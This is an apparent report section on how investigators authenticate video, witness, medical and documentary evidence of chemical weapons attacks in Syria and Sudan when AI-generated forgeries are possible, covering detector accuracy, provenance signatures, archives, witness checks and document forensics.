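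The likelihood ratio that forensic chemists use can be applied here. At that setting, WaveRep is about 14 times as likely to flag a fake video as a real one, so a flag is fairly strong evidence that a video is fake. If WaveRep does not flag the video, the ratio is 0.86 ÷ 0.99, or 0.87, which is almost no evidence either way. Most flags can still be wrong when fakes are rare. If witnesses hand over 1,000 videos, of which ten are fake, WaveRep would flag one or two of the fakes and about ten real videos, so roughly seven flags in eight would be wrong.

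Unfamiliar material is part of the problem. Liang and colleagues ran seven traditional detectors on their crisis videos and measured the AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random fake above a random real video. Guessing gives 50%. The detectors had scored between 67.6% and 98.6% on public reference collections, but on the crisis videos their average for each generator was between 43.9% and 57.3%. Compression accounts for much of the rest of the problem, as the table shows.

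| Detector | Measure | Before | Processing | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveRep (Liu and colleagues) | AUC | 0.93 | Five or more simulated reposts | About 0.5 |
| Skyra-RL (Liu and colleagues) | AUC | 0.63 | Simulated reposts | About 0.57 |
| D3 (Liu and colleagues) | AUC | 0.69 | Simulated reposts | 0.69 |
| Five versions of detectors built on language models, average (Liang and colleagues) | Share of fakes identified | 46.0% | Re-encoding, lower resolution, lower frame rate and a news badge | 1.4% |

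Activists and broadcasters often put a logo on their footage. Adding a news badge to re-encoded videos, without changing the scene, lowered the share of fakes that these detectors identified from 29.9% to 14.0%.

D3, the most stable detector in the table, was no better than guessing on the crisis videos of Liang and colleagues. A detector's score on one collection therefore does little to predict its score on another, and investigators cannot know in advance which collection their case resembles.

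Two of the detectors that reason about content missed many more fakes in scenes of war, crime or disaster than in general scenes, probably because viewers expect such scenes to be chaotic and poorly filmed. Real clips with hunting autofocus, grainy low-light noise or similar camera effects were also much more likely to trigger false alarms. A frightened person filming at night with a cheap phone would produce clips like these. For D3, the false alarm rate was 39 percentage points higher on clips with such effects.

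Both studies tested only the picture, not the sound, and neither reports results for commercial services such as Hive Moderation, which rated a fake video of an attack on the Burj Khalifa in Dubai as 99.9% likely to be AI-generated. Detectors should do better on original files than on reposted ones, since WaveRep scored 0.93 before compression. But an investigator who receives a clip through WhatsApp should give no weight to a detector result of "real".

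### Human judges

People do little better when they see a clip without context. Liu and colleagues showed 22 clips, 12 of them fake, to 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists. The viewers were right 54.7% of the time, about the same as the 54.5% they would have scored by calling every clip fake. They marked a third of the real clips as fake. The specialists caught 33% of the fakes and the students 46%, but 13 specialists and 22 clips are too few to show that expertise hurts.

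In the larger study by Liang and colleagues, each video went to three of 20 reviewers, who could answer "real", "uncertain" or "generated". They recognised 60.3% of the generated videos, but the rate depended heavily on the generator: 40.7% for Seedance 2.0 and 75.8% for OmniWeaving. Five reviewers in a row accepted 633 of the fakes as real. The reviewers also answered "generated" in 22.8% of their judgments on genuine crisis videos, so real victims would often be disbelieved.

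These experiments measure viewers' first impressions. Unlike an investigator, the viewers could not find out who uploaded a clip, visit the street, interview the person who filmed it or look for other recordings. The results are a reason not to let anyone, expert or not, authenticate a video just by looking at it.

Liang and colleagues also varied how much real material the generator received. Detectors built on language models identified 70.5% of the fakes generated from a text description alone, 42.7% of those generated from a real first frame, and 28.3% of those generated from real first and last frames. So the fakes built from real frames, which are the most likely to pass geolocation, are also harder for this type of detector to identify.

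### Signatures, watermarks and timestamps

An investigator can look for a record of where a file came from instead of searching for signs of forgery. Several systems create such records, and the records prove different things.

Microsoft, Adobe and Samsung have adopted C2PA, an open standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A camera or editing program attaches a record of how it made or changed the file and signs that record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if the file has been changed since. The protection depends on the device's security. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture that it had not taken. Platforms may also remove the record, and most phones in war zones never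 add one.

eyeWitness to Atrocities is an app that the International Bar Association launched in 2015 for people who document war crimes. It records the time, the location and nearby network signals along with the picture, calculates a fingerprint of the file and sends a copy to a secure server. The user cannot import an existing picture, which closes the easiest route for a fake. The app helps only if the person has installed it before the attack and has a connection at some point afterwards.

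Google's SynthID marks the output of the company's own AI tools with an invisible pattern. Google's detector found the pattern in the altered picture of the base in Bahrain and in a fake image of Netanyahu's body under rubble. Most generators that people can download and run themselves don't add this mark, so its absence is weak evidence that an image is real. A marked image may also be a genuine photograph that someone only sharpened with a Google tool.

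A hash is a short string of characters that a public formula calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different string. If an outside service signs the hash together with the current time, the owner can later prove that the exact file existed by then, without having shown it to anyone. A reposted copy will not match, because compression changes the file.

The Berkeley Protocol, a manual published in 2020 by the UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, sets standards for investigators who collect evidence from the internet. For example, they should save the page address, the surrounding page and the time of capture, calculate a hash, and record each step of their verification.

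| Method | What it proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA signature from a camera | A device with a particular key signed this file, and the file has not changed since | That the scene was real, or that nobody had misused the key |
| eyeWitness capture | The app took the picture with these phone readings, and the stored copy is intact | That the people in it were not acting |
| SynthID watermark | One of Google's AI tools made or edited at least part of the image | How much it changed; and without the mark, nothing |
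| Hash with trusted timestamp | This exact file existed by that time | When somebody made it, or what it shows |
| Berkeley Protocol | Investigators can document how they found and tested an item | That the item is genuine |

None of these methods detects staging. If actors pour water over one another in a real clinic and film it with a signing camera, the footage will carry a valid signature. Russia alleged this kind of staging in the hospital video from Douma, and a signature would not have settled the argument. Signatures would still remove one of the three allegations that critics make, so the dispute could concentrate on the scene and the reasoning.

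Accepting only signed footage would be a mistake for the same reason as accepting only inspectors' samples. The people under attack rarely have the newest phones, and a government that cuts off the internet could prevent them from sending anything to a server. Investigators should give signed footage extra weight, but they should not distrust a witness because their footage is unsigned.

### The Syrian archives

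Footage is easier to authenticate if somebody can prove that it predates convincing AI-generated video. OpenAI presented Sora, the first model to generate fairly convincing clips of up to a minute, in February 2024, and Google's Veo 3 added synchronised sound in May 2025. A video proven to have existed in 2018 cannot have come from either. A forger then had visual effects software, computer games and actors, all of which take more work and leave evidence that specialists know well.

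The proof of age has to come from someone other than the person who supplies the video. YouTube's upload date is useful because the company has no stake in Syrian attributions and nobody outside it can change the date. But platforms delete videos, and in 2017 YouTube removed thousands of Syrian ones after it introduced automatic screening for extremist content. The Syrian Archive, a project of the Berlin organisation Mnemonic, has collected footage of the war since 2014, partly to save it from such deletions, and hashes what it saves. The OPCW has its own collection, including the hundreds of photographs and videos that witnesses to the Khan Shaykhun attack gave the FFM in 2017.

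These collections have become more valuable since video models improved, because nobody can now create a comparable one. If a new recording of the Douma attack surfaced today, investigators would have to examine it fully, starting with where it had been for eight years. They would need much less work to check whether a copy that three institutions had stored since 2018 was AI-generated.

The date an archive hashed a file also matters. If an outside service signed the hash in 2018, it is excellent evidence that the file existed then. If the archive calculated the hash in 2018 but kept it only on its own computers, outsiders have to trust the archive about the date. If somebody hashes an old file for the first time in 2026, the timestamp proves only that the file existed in 2026, after capable generative models appeared.

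The OPCW and the archives could still help by publishing the hashes of their holdings now. The hashes would reveal nothing about the witnesses or the pictures, and they would prevent anyone from adding a file later and claiming it had always been there. For the years before 2026, the institutions would have to rely on access logs, backups with known dates and agreement among different organisations' copies.

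Even an old video can show a staged scene, carry the wrong caption, or be missing a crucial part that an editor cut. If several archives hold copies of the same upload, the matching copies show that the file is old but do not corroborate its content.

### Chlorine allegations in Sudan

The alleged use of chlorine in Sudan shows how far imagery can support an allegation without an inspection. Sudan's army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. In January 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on the army's commander, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and alleged that his forces had used chemical weapons, but it published no evidence. According to Human Rights Watch's *Disturbing Reports of Sudan’s Military Using Chlorine Gas* (2025), the broadcaster France 24 provided the first public support for the allegation in October 2025.

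France 24 examined two incidents north of Khartoum, at the Garri military base on 5 September 2024 and at the al-Jaili oil refinery on 13 September. The RSF held both sites. France 24 geolocated photographs and videos that showed a yellow-green cloud and chlorine containers near small craters. Human Rights Watch independently checked the locations of the videos. *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon* (Kimball, 2026) describes the result as strong evidence.

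The best evidence is a marking on one of the containers, which ties it to a shipment of liquid chlorine that an Indian company sent to Port Sudan in August 2024 for treating drinking water, according to ADF's *Evidence Supports Claim That Sudan Army Used Chlorine Gas Against RSF* (2025). The US military's Africa Command publishes ADF, and Washington is one of the accusers. The container is almost certainly real, because a forger generating the picture in September 2024 would have had to know about a delivery only weeks old and reproduce its markings legibly, which the image models of that time did badly.

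It is harder to establish whether an aircraft dropped the container. RSF fighters took the pictures at Garri, and one of them addresses al-Burhan in the footage, according to a transcript on Dailymotion. They controlled the site and had an obvious interest in accusing the army. The container probably started out in army territory, since the port was the seat of the army's government, but the fighters could have looted it from a water plant or captured a lorry carrying it. At Kafr Zeita, the IIT could answer the equivalent objection by measuring the dent in the steel and the copper in the valve. No laboratory has published such measurements from Sudan.

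France 24 found photographs and videos posted in September 2024, but the still of the yellow-green cloud that Human Rights Watch reproduces comes from a video that a pro-RSF account posted in May 2025. By then image and video generators had improved considerably, and a coloured cloud over a real landscape is easier to fake than a serial number. Investigators should look for an earlier copy of the video and, if they find none, ask for the original phone. The later date is not evidence that the video is false, but the case should not depend on the video.

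In September 2026, The New York Times and The Washington Post published investigations on the same day, based on more than 150 leaked intelligence records, photographs, videos and intercepted messages, according to allAfrica's *Leaked Intelligence Sheds New Light On Sudan Military's Alleged Chlorine Weapons Programme* (2026). *Sudan Military Faces Scrutiny Over Chlorine Bombs* (2026), a summary of the New York Times story, says the material describes bomb tests and a secretive unit that made chlorine munitions, with some of the chlorine coming from a civilian water treatment plant. The Post's documents pointed to a stockpile of 290 chemical munitions.

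The Post said that Middle Eastern security officials had supplied its material. According to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026), over two dozen intelligence officials, weapons inspectors and human rights experts called it credible, but cautioned that certainty would require access to the sites and to witnesses. Their caution is right because states in the region have taken sides in the war, and an AI model could now help to fabricate a dossier of photographs, messages and documents from 2026. Experts can judge whether the content is plausible, but a good forgery would be plausible too. The newspapers' sources could strengthen the dossier by giving investigators the original files and devices and explaining how they obtained them.

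Days later, Euronews' *Investigation alleges chemical weapons use in Sudan* (2026) revealed a 32-page report by a team led by former OPCW officials. The team interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi, two of whom separately described a military aircraft over the refinery, barrel-like objects, a strange smell and about 20 workers with acute breathing problems. The officials found the evidence credible and consistent but could not identify the substance or conclude that it was a chemical weapon. Harding (2026), in *Former investigators have 'every reason to believe' chemical weapons were used*, calls the refinery case "very strong" but circumstantial. The report also rests partly on photographs and videos from people who believed they had been exposed. Al Bayan's *تحقيق يكشف أدلة على احتمال استخدام أسلحة كيميائية في السودان* (2026) reports that Euronews saw the photographs but could neither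 examine the videos nor speak to the witnesses. The imagery has therefore had less outside scrutiny than readers might assume from the number of news stories.

The combined evidence makes it likely that chlorine escaped from containers at both places. The two witnesses' accounts point to the army as the attacker, as does its air force, since the RSF was the side under attack from the air. But the attribution lacks nearly all the support that physical evidence provided in Syria. Investigators would need the containers, the refinery clinic's records and archived satellite images of the craters. The army has held the refinery since January 2025, and the leaked material describes an apparent effort to erase evidence.

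Sudan's government denies American claims that its army used chemical weapons. Its envoy rejected them at the UN Security Council in July 2026, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Again Rejects U.S. Claims That Army Used Chemical Weapons* (2026), and the army threatened to sue The New York Times. But Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int’l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026) reports that the government also said in July that it was ready to cooperate with the OPCW.

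Inspectors could test that offer by asking to visit the refinery. Human Rights Watch wants member states to support a challenge inspection, the Convention's procedure for checking a member's territory at short notice when another member suspects a violation. The IIT cannot investigate because its mandate covers only Syria. If a team goes, it should bring the France 24 pictures. Inspectors could use photographs with known coordinates to find which tree to dig beside, and chemists could then test whether the soil and any remaining metal match what the photographs show.

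## Checking witnesses, medical records and official documents

The former OPCW officials who looked into the attack on the Sudanese refinery relied largely on what eight people told them in Nairobi. Witnesses can describe details that photographs lack, such as the smell of a gas, the time it arrived and how long people were ill. They can also be mistaken, frightened or partisan, and generative models can now imitate them.

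### How the IIT finds and interviews witnesses

The Convention's Verification Annex, reproduced in Acts Online's *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*, gives inspectors the right to interview and examine people who may have been affected by an attack, and to interview eyewitnesses and medical staff. That right was of little use to the IIT while Assad's government kept the team out of Syria, and it often found witnesses through organisations that already knew them.

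An annex to the OPCW's Kafr Zeita report sets out the terms for such intermediaries. The IIT does not pay them. They must ensure that nobody has unduly influenced or pressured a person to speak, including by paying for a statement. They must also protect the identities and statements of people at risk. The IIT had already announced general principles for working with outside bodies in a 2019 OPCW note on its working methods, and SNHR has signed those principles.

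Investigators have only an organisation's word that it follows the rule against pressuring witnesses, and these organisations want convictions. Nidal Shikhani directs the Chemical Violations Documentation Center of Syria, which verifies testimony and passes case files to international bodies. *Shikhani says accountability for chemical attacks in Syria essential for justice* (Alzuhairi, 2026) reports that he has called for continued pursuit of those responsible for Douma. That is not evidence of coaching, but investigators can check for it by interviewing each witness alone and asking how the organisation found them, whom they have already told and whether anyone paid for their journey.

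Intermediaries' victim lists need checking too. Jeles reports that Shikhani puts the toll of chemical attacks in Syria at 3,234 dead and more than 14,000 injured. SNHR counts 1,514 dead and 11,212 injured. Because the totals differ so much, investigators can't use either as a register of victims and have to establish each case separately.

The IIT uses only information that people have given with informed consent. It does not approach a potential witness if it has reason to believe that contact would endanger them. This rule is right, but it probably skews the evidence towards people who can talk safely. While Assad was in power, a serving mechanic at Hama Airbase would have known more about the helicopter than anyone in Kafr Zeita, but would also have been in far more danger for talking.

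*Interviewing of witnesses/victims*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives guidance on interviews for the Secretary-General's mechanism. Investigators should ask unambiguous questions, avoid leading ones and let people describe what they saw, heard or felt. They should also ask for a sketch map and a drawing of any munition, and record every interview. At Kafr Zeita, the sketches of the cylinder's fins later supported a specialist's reconstruction from photographs.

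Most IIT investigators and witnesses need an interpreter to talk to each other, and interpreters working live make mistakes. Language professionals therefore translate a full transcript into English afterwards, and the team compares it with what the interpreter said. The IIT now conducts some interviews entirely in the witness's language. Small differences in translation can matter. In everyday Arabic, for example, the same word can mean chlorine or household bleach, and at least 13 Kafr Zeita witnesses compared the smell to chlorine-based cleaning products.

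### The Kafr Zeita statements

The IIT assessed 53 witness statements about Kafr Zeita. Its annex mentions 23 witnesses it contacted and 29 earlier FFM statements, which makes 52. The team went back to some people for clarification, so a second interview may account for the difference, and the 53 statements may come from fewer than 53 people.

Only three of the statements came from women, so the IIT had very little testimony about their exposure. Hospital staff decontaminated women differently, washing only their hands and feet and giving them clean clothes, so their exposure may have lasted longer.

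At least 14 witnesses described a dark yellow cloud in the light of the setting sun, which does not fit the rest of the report. The sun set at 18:16 that day, but the IIT dates the attack to between 19:00 and 19:40. The first social media alert about an attack went out at 19:17, an hour after sunset, when it would have been nearly dark. The moon was new, so there was no moonlight either.

The witnesses may have meant a last glow in the west, or the IIT may have summarised their words loosely. Eight years of conversation may also have given them a shared but mistaken memory of this detail. Another possibility is that the attack happened earlier. Witnesses also placed it shortly after the sunset prayer, although people can pray well after sunset. If the IIT's time is too late, its experts may have searched the wrong part of Hama's flight records for the helicopter. An earlier attack is unlikely,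 because eighteen witnesses and the alert support the later time, but the IIT should explain the discrepancy.

A forger who checked sunset times would have avoided this mistake. Minor errors are normal in honest testimony, so investigators should be at least as suspicious of a set of statements with no errors as of one with a few minor ones.

### Symptoms and hospital records

The IIT identified at least 62 people with symptoms consistent with chlorine. Two hospitals treated at least 35 of them. Nobody died. Most had irritated eyes, noses and throats, and were coughing, wheezing and short of breath. The worst affected coughed up blood, turned blue from lack of oxygen and became less conscious.

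Two toxicologists new to the case compared anonymised accounts from 28 people, including patients, rescuers and others at the scene, with the expected medical effects of chlorine. They also had medical records, photographs and videos. They rated at least 20 casualties as mild or moderate and one as severe, and concluded that the cause was an irritant gas of intermediate water solubility, such as chlorine. Very soluble gases, such as ammonia, mostly attack the eyes, nose and throat, while poorly soluble ones, such as phosgene, can reach deep into the lungs and cause few symptoms at first. Chlorine irritates both the upper airways and the lungs.

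Anonymizing the accounts keeps a witness's name or allegiance from swaying the experts. But both toxicologists also reviewed the FFM's report, which had already concluded that someone used a chlorine cylinder as a weapon, so they knew the expected answer. In a stricter test, the IIT would add accounts from people caught in an ordinary air strike, who also cough and have sore eyes from the dust, and ask the toxicologists to pick out the gas victims.

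The IIT acknowledges that the symptoms are not exclusive to chlorine. They are also evidence against only one of its two staging scenarios, in which people acted out the symptoms. That would have required dozens of people to perform convincingly and medical staff to take part. In the other scenario, somebody released real chlorine on the ground, and the patients would have been just as ill as after an air attack.

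Hospital records help most when several institutions kept them. Staff evacuated the first hospital, Al Maghara, that night because some of them had fallen ill too. Five severe cases went to intensive care at a second hospital, about 4 kilometres from the point of impact. The IIT knows the names of at least three of these patients, two of whom later needed treatment at other Syrian hospitals. A language model can write a plausible patient file with oxygen readings and doses, but a forger would also need matching entries in the admission books of several hospitals, in the right place among unrelated patients.

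### Synthetic witnesses

In 2025 the plaintiffs in a California civil case, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, submitted videos in which a witness appeared to testify in their favour. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the woman's face hardly moved and that her mannerisms seemed to repeat. Heaton, Cleary and Navin write in *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* that the videos were AI-generated imitations of a real person. According to the court order quoted by EDRM, an American organisation that works on electronic evidence, the judge compared the videos with another recording of the same woman. One plaintiff also said at a hearing that some of the people in the videos had died or that she could not contact them. The judge dismissed the case.

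These fakes were crude, and generators have improved since. University of Colorado Boulder (2025) summarises a report by 20 experts on how easily the new tools create fraudulent testimony. Investigators should therefore expect future fake witnesses to have faces that move and natural gestures. The judge's other checks, comparing the testimony with a genuine recording and asking where the witness was, will still work.

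A live video interview is open to the same fraud. Software can replace a caller's face and voice as they speak, so a stranger could pose as a doctor who investigators know worked at the hospital. Somebody could also invent a witness, complete with a scanned identity card, family photographs and a few years of social media posts.

Sets of written statements may be the easiest to fabricate. Investigators used to recognise coached witnesses partly by repeated phrases, but a language model can write 50 accounts of the same attack that agree on the essentials, differ plausibly on the rest and suit each speaker's age, job and dialect. Real people could also learn these accounts and recite them in person. Agreement among statements is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be. How much weaker depends on whether the witnesses could have had a common source, so investigators must consider this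 when they combine the evidence.

Large collections of testimony existed before these tools. In a document that Russia circulated (United Nations, 2020), the head of a Russian foundation presented an investigation of Douma based on more than 300 testimonies. The witnesses were presumably real, but an interested party had chosen them, and collecting more testimonies in the same way would not have corrected that bias.

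### Ways to check a witness, and their costs

Meeting a witness in person rules out face and voice cloning, so anyone who has invented a witness would have to hire an actor. It also takes time and can be dangerous. In its May 2026 monthly report, the OPCW said it had postponed all interviews and field visits planned in Syria from late February to April because of unrest, and had rescheduled them for June. Travel can also expose the witness, since neighbours notice a three-day absence. As a compromise, a diplomat or UN employee could sit beside the witness during a video call, though one more person would then know the witness's identity.

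Interviewers can ask for details that a false witness is unlikely to have rehearsed, such as which door the stretchers came through, who was shouting, or what the witness did with their shoes. They can compare a witness's sketch map with a satellite image from the month of the attack, and one person's answers with another's. During a call, a false witness could use a model to answer questions about anything visible in published maps and photographs, so the best questions concern things that only people at the scene would know.

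Honest witnesses fail such tests as well. The IIT reports that some people from Kafr Zeita had trouble recalling details after eight years, and fear and injury damage memory further. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of fraud, but an interviewer should look more closely at a witness who answers every question perfectly. The FFM took its 29 statements before its January 2022 report, when convincing live impersonation was much harder, so the IIT could compare these earlier statements with what the same people say now, and in principle compare their voices too.

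Checking a witness's identity is the most reliable method, but also the most dangerous for the witness. An investigator can compare the name with the civil register, the hospital's admission book and relatives' accounts, but with each enquiry somebody learns that the witness is talking to investigators. The OPCW also gives every member state the paragraphs it withholds from the public version of a report, so a witness's name is not safe even in the confidential version.

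The new Syrian authorities have supplied lists of witnesses that the IIT requested, Shikhani says. The lists make it easier to find people and confirm their identities, but they also show the government whom the team may interview. Although the government no longer protects the accused, a witness may hesitate to say anything that embarrasses the armed groups that opposed Assad, because some of their members now govern. The IIT should therefore find some of its witnesses without the lists.

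### Traces in the body

A blood sample can confirm a witness's identity as well as their exposure. An invented witness cannot provide one, and DNA can show that a sample came from the person who gave the statement. Investigators still need a reliable record of who drew the blood and when.

Sarin attaches to enzymes that the nervous system needs and disables them. It also attaches to proteins in the blood, where laboratories can find it after the free agent has gone. An ordinary hospital test shows only that the enzyme has stopped working, which some pesticides can also cause. The designated laboratories identify what is attached, and pesticides usually leave a different residue. But part of the attached sarin can break off within hours, and what remains may look the same as the residue of closely related agents. This is one reason investigators write "sarin or a sarin-like substance".

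Sulfur mustard attaches to DNA and proteins, including haemoglobin in red blood cells. These cells live for about 120 days. Those carrying the mustard disappear at a roughly steady rate, so about half remain after two months and almost none after four.

| Agent | What remains in the body | Roughly how long | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarin | Breakdown product in urine and blood | One to two weeks | Very little |
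| Sarin | Agent attached to blood proteins | Several weeks | Related nerve agents, in some cases |
| Sulfur mustard | Agent attached to haemoglobin | Up to four months | Very little |
| Chlorine | Chlorinated proteins and fats | Hours to days | Inflammation, bleach |

Chlorine reacts almost immediately and mostly turns into chloride, which blood already contains in large amounts. It also chlorinates some proteins and fats, but white blood cells do the same when they fight an infection. Chemists have found more specific chlorinated fats in the lungs of exposed mice, where they lasted for about three days. Few hospitals in a war would collect lung fluid from patients to test for these fats.

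The FFM's confidence in its results reflected the evidence it had. In a 2015 letter to the Security Council, the UN Secretary-General noted that the FFM had confirmed the use of sulfur mustard with "utmost confidence", but had called the use of a chemical "probably containing the element chlorine" only likely (United Nations (2015)). The evidence for mustard included blood from casualties, while investigators had to rely more on witnesses, doctors and objects for chlorine.

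A negative result from a sample taken in time can also be informative. The OPCW relied on such results when it stated in its interim report on Douma that it had found no nerve agent, which led to a dispute about the victims' symptoms.

Few laboratories had experience testing blood and urine for chemical agents when the Syrian war began. According to OPCW (2024), the OPCW's network had never received an authentic sample before 2013, and by February 2024 it had 19 laboratories in 14 countries for this work. The IIT opened the Kafr Zeita case more than seven years after the attack, too late for any of these laboratories to help with the patients.

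### What exhumation can add

Investigators who arrive too late for blood samples can sometimes examine the dead. DNA from relatives can identify the bodies, which would disprove a claim that the victims never existed. Bullet or shrapnel wounds on the bones can suggest that people died in another way. If a family says that five members died in one house, the grave should contain five related people of the right ages.

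Poisoning is harder to prove from buried remains. After the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, Japanese chemists found a breakdown product of sarin in the victims' brain tissue, but pathologists had preserved that tissue in formalin. In an ordinary grave the soft tissue decays, including the lungs, where chlorine does most of its damage, so investigators cannot expect to find evidence of chlorine in a skeleton.

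In 1992, human rights investigators exhumed skeletons in Birjinni, a Kurdish village in Iraq that government aircraft had bombed four years earlier. The bones showed no wounds, which is consistent with poisoning but also with many other causes of death. The chemical proof came from soil in the bomb craters, where the British laboratory at Porton Down found traces of sulfur mustard and of sarin's breakdown products. Exhumed remains are therefore most useful when investigators also test other samples from the same place.

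Exhumation can also do harm. Families may object on religious grounds or find it unbearable, and investigators can destroy irreplaceable evidence if they open a grave carelessly. They need the relatives' consent, a plan for reburial and a specific question that exhumation could settle. At Kafr Zeita nobody died, so there was no grave to open.

### The documents that Syria submitted

Official documents might show who ordered an attack, which investigators cannot learn from patients or graves. According to Jeles, the 100,000 or so documents that Syria has given the OPCW cover the manufacture, storage and transport of chemical agents, the roles of staff at research centres and educational institutions, and the people who issued orders to use the weapons. Shikhani gave this description and figure in a television interview in October 2026. The Jeles article also dates an attack on the town of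 Khan al-Assal to October 2012, although it happened in March 2013, so the article's details need checking.

The figure probably refers to pages. By May, the OPCW had received 37 sealed boxes, 34 in January and three in March. The last three together held over 7,500 pages. At that rate, all 37 would hold about 92,500 pages, and inspectors have found thousands more at the sites. There must be considerably fewer separate orders, letters and logs.

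How the documents reached the OPCW matters as much as their number. By March 2026 its staff had collected more than 6,000 documents themselves at the places they visited, according to the transcript in Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). Inspectors can describe the room and shelf where they found these documents, and the papers beside them. The boxes, however, came from the government, 13 months after Assad fled. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a box since it was closed, but not what the person who closed it put in or left out.

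### How investigators authenticate an archive

Examiners can physically test an original document by looking at the paper and ink, the pressure of a stamp, the dents left by a pen and the rust around a staple. In 1983 the German magazine *Stern* published what it believed were Hitler's diaries, after handwriting experts had compared them with samples that included work by the same forger. The paper contained a whitener that manufacturers had introduced only after the war. Forged reference samples can make a comparison misleading, so investigators of the Syrian archive should take their reference signatures from outside the archive.

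Investigators can also check an order against office logs. Government offices normally number their letters and log them when sending or receiving them. An order numbered 417 should appear in the sender's log between 416 and 418, with a suitable date, and the receiving office should have its own entry. A forger who wants to add an order has to alter or replace both logs.

An operation also leaves records in offices that had no reason to mention chemicals, such as records of a helicopter's fuel, crew and maintenance, or of the truck and guard assigned to a munition. Agreement between archives is most valuable when different parties hold them. The OPCW can compare the boxes with papers that its inspectors found, and lists of weapons with the bombs found in May 2026. Fernando Arias, then its Director-General, said that the discovery of the bombs confirmed that Assad's government had withheld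 information and tried to mislead the OPCW, according to Arab News.

Inconsistent statements had exposed the Syrian government long before. In 2016 Arias's predecessor, Ahmet Üzümcü, called many of Syria's answers about its weapons programme "not scientifically or technically plausible", and complained that new information often changed the story or raised new questions, and in some cases contradicted earlier accounts, according to Al-Bab (2025). A government with a good language model could now check each answer against its earlier ones, but its answers would still have to match the physical evidence in the ground.

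People who worked in the programme can explain abbreviations, recognise signatures and say who normally received copies. The OPCW has held several rounds of interviews with former chemical weapons experts. Interviewers should ask them to describe a form before showing it to them, or they may simply agree with what it says. Some insiders may be suspects. Syria was preparing a first court hearing for people linked to the programme in September 2026, according to CNA's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026). A defendant has reason to confirm papers that blame a superior and deny those with their own signature, so confirmation is most convincing when the document harms the person confirming it.

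An authentic document can still be false. If the IIT's experts are right about Hama Airbase, its flight records are genuine but omit the helicopter that attacked Kafr Zeita. Authentication establishes only who wrote a document and when, so investigators also have to ask why the author wrote it.

### Why scans are weaker evidence now

In 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency received copies of letters that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. It found within days that they were forgeries. One letter, dated 2000, had the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. The agency could detect the forgery without the originals because the forger had not checked basic facts.

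A language model can check such facts in seconds. It can also invent the routine correspondence that makes an archive convincing, and an image model can turn the text into scans of creased, stamped and signed pages. Investigators who have only a scan cannot test the paper or ink. They can test only the content, and forgeries made with these models pass those tests most easily.

A scan is stronger evidence if OPCW staff made it, because their records show that a physical sheet existed on the day of the scan and that they saw it. When a file arrives by email, people outside the sender's office may never have seen a paper original. The scans of the Syrian boxes are therefore better evidence than most leaked files.

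The OPCW scanned the documents in the three boxes it received in March and returned them to the Syrian authorities. In December 2025 it had asked for copies of documents and for information about anything else found at the sites, such as electronic devices. Leaving the originals in Syria respects the country's ownership, and its courts will need them. But if they are lost in a fire or a change of government, an accused officer could call the scans synthetic, and the OPCW would have no originals to test.

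With 100,000 pages, too many to examine under a microscope, the OPCW could test a random sample. If one page in a thousand were forged, a sample of 3,000 would include at least one forgery about 95% of the time. Sampling would therefore protect well against large-scale fabrication, provided the examiners recognised a forgery when they saw one, but poorly against a single false order, which the sample would include only 3% of the time.

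The tests should therefore focus on the few pages that an attribution depends on. If the boxes contain an order for the attack on Kafr Zeita, the IIT should ask Damascus for the original sheet, the register that lists it and the pages filed on either side of it, and have a forensic laboratory examine them together.

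## Combining the evidence into a finding

Investigators have to combine items of evidence that differ greatly in strength, and any item may be mistaken or forged. Even an authentic order for an attack does not prove that anyone carried it out, and a dented cylinder does not show who ordered the attack. The IIT bases its conclusions on the "combination, consistency, and corroboration" of all its information, not on any single item.

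### Rival scenarios

When the IIT planned its Kafr Zeita investigation, it set out four scenarios, including two in which the attack was staged. The last column of the table gives the strongest evidence in the OPCW report against each one.

| Scenario | Patients' symptoms | Main points against it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody brought a real agent to the valley and planted a cylinder from an earlier attack | Real | The valve's fresh colour; no report of another recent attack nearby |
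| Somebody planted an empty commercial cylinder, and people acted as casualties | Acted | Chlorine traces on the cylinder; medical records from two hospitals |
| An aircraft delivered the chemical | Real | Denials by Assad's government, and its argument that such an attack would have been futile |
| Somebody launched or released the chemical in another way | Real | The speed of impact; no sign of a rocket motor |

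For each scenario, the team also considered whether commanders had ordered the operation or a rogue unit had acted alone. The team dropped scenarios that had no supporting evidence and could not explain the information from separate sources.

Listing the rival scenarios early helps to show which evidence is useful. A smell of chlorine and patients who are really ill fit three of the four scenarios, so even 50 witnesses to them cannot distinguish an air attack from a release on the ground. Pope, Jøsang and McAnally (2006) warn that analysts who do not evaluate every reasonable alternative can easily reach a wrong conclusion, especially if an adversary has manipulated the evidence.

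The valley made military sense as a target, although Assad's government called a chlorine attack there futile because the ground was open. Armed groups used caves in the valley as command positions, and the cylinder hit the ground near two ventilation openings. Chlorine is about 2.5 times as heavy as air, so it sinks into low places.

The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) used the same method for Khan Shaykhun. Its *Seventh report* (2017) started with eight scenarios, including some that governments had proposed, and narrowed them to three: an aerial bomb, a staged explosion on the ground, and an air strike that hit a store of toxic chemicals. It found nothing to connect the sarin with either of the buildings where such a store might have been. Experts calculated that a ground charge big enough to make the crater would have damaged the surroundings much more, yet a metal cabinet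 three to five metres away had no significant holes. The JIM called a staged explosion less likely but could not rule it out completely.

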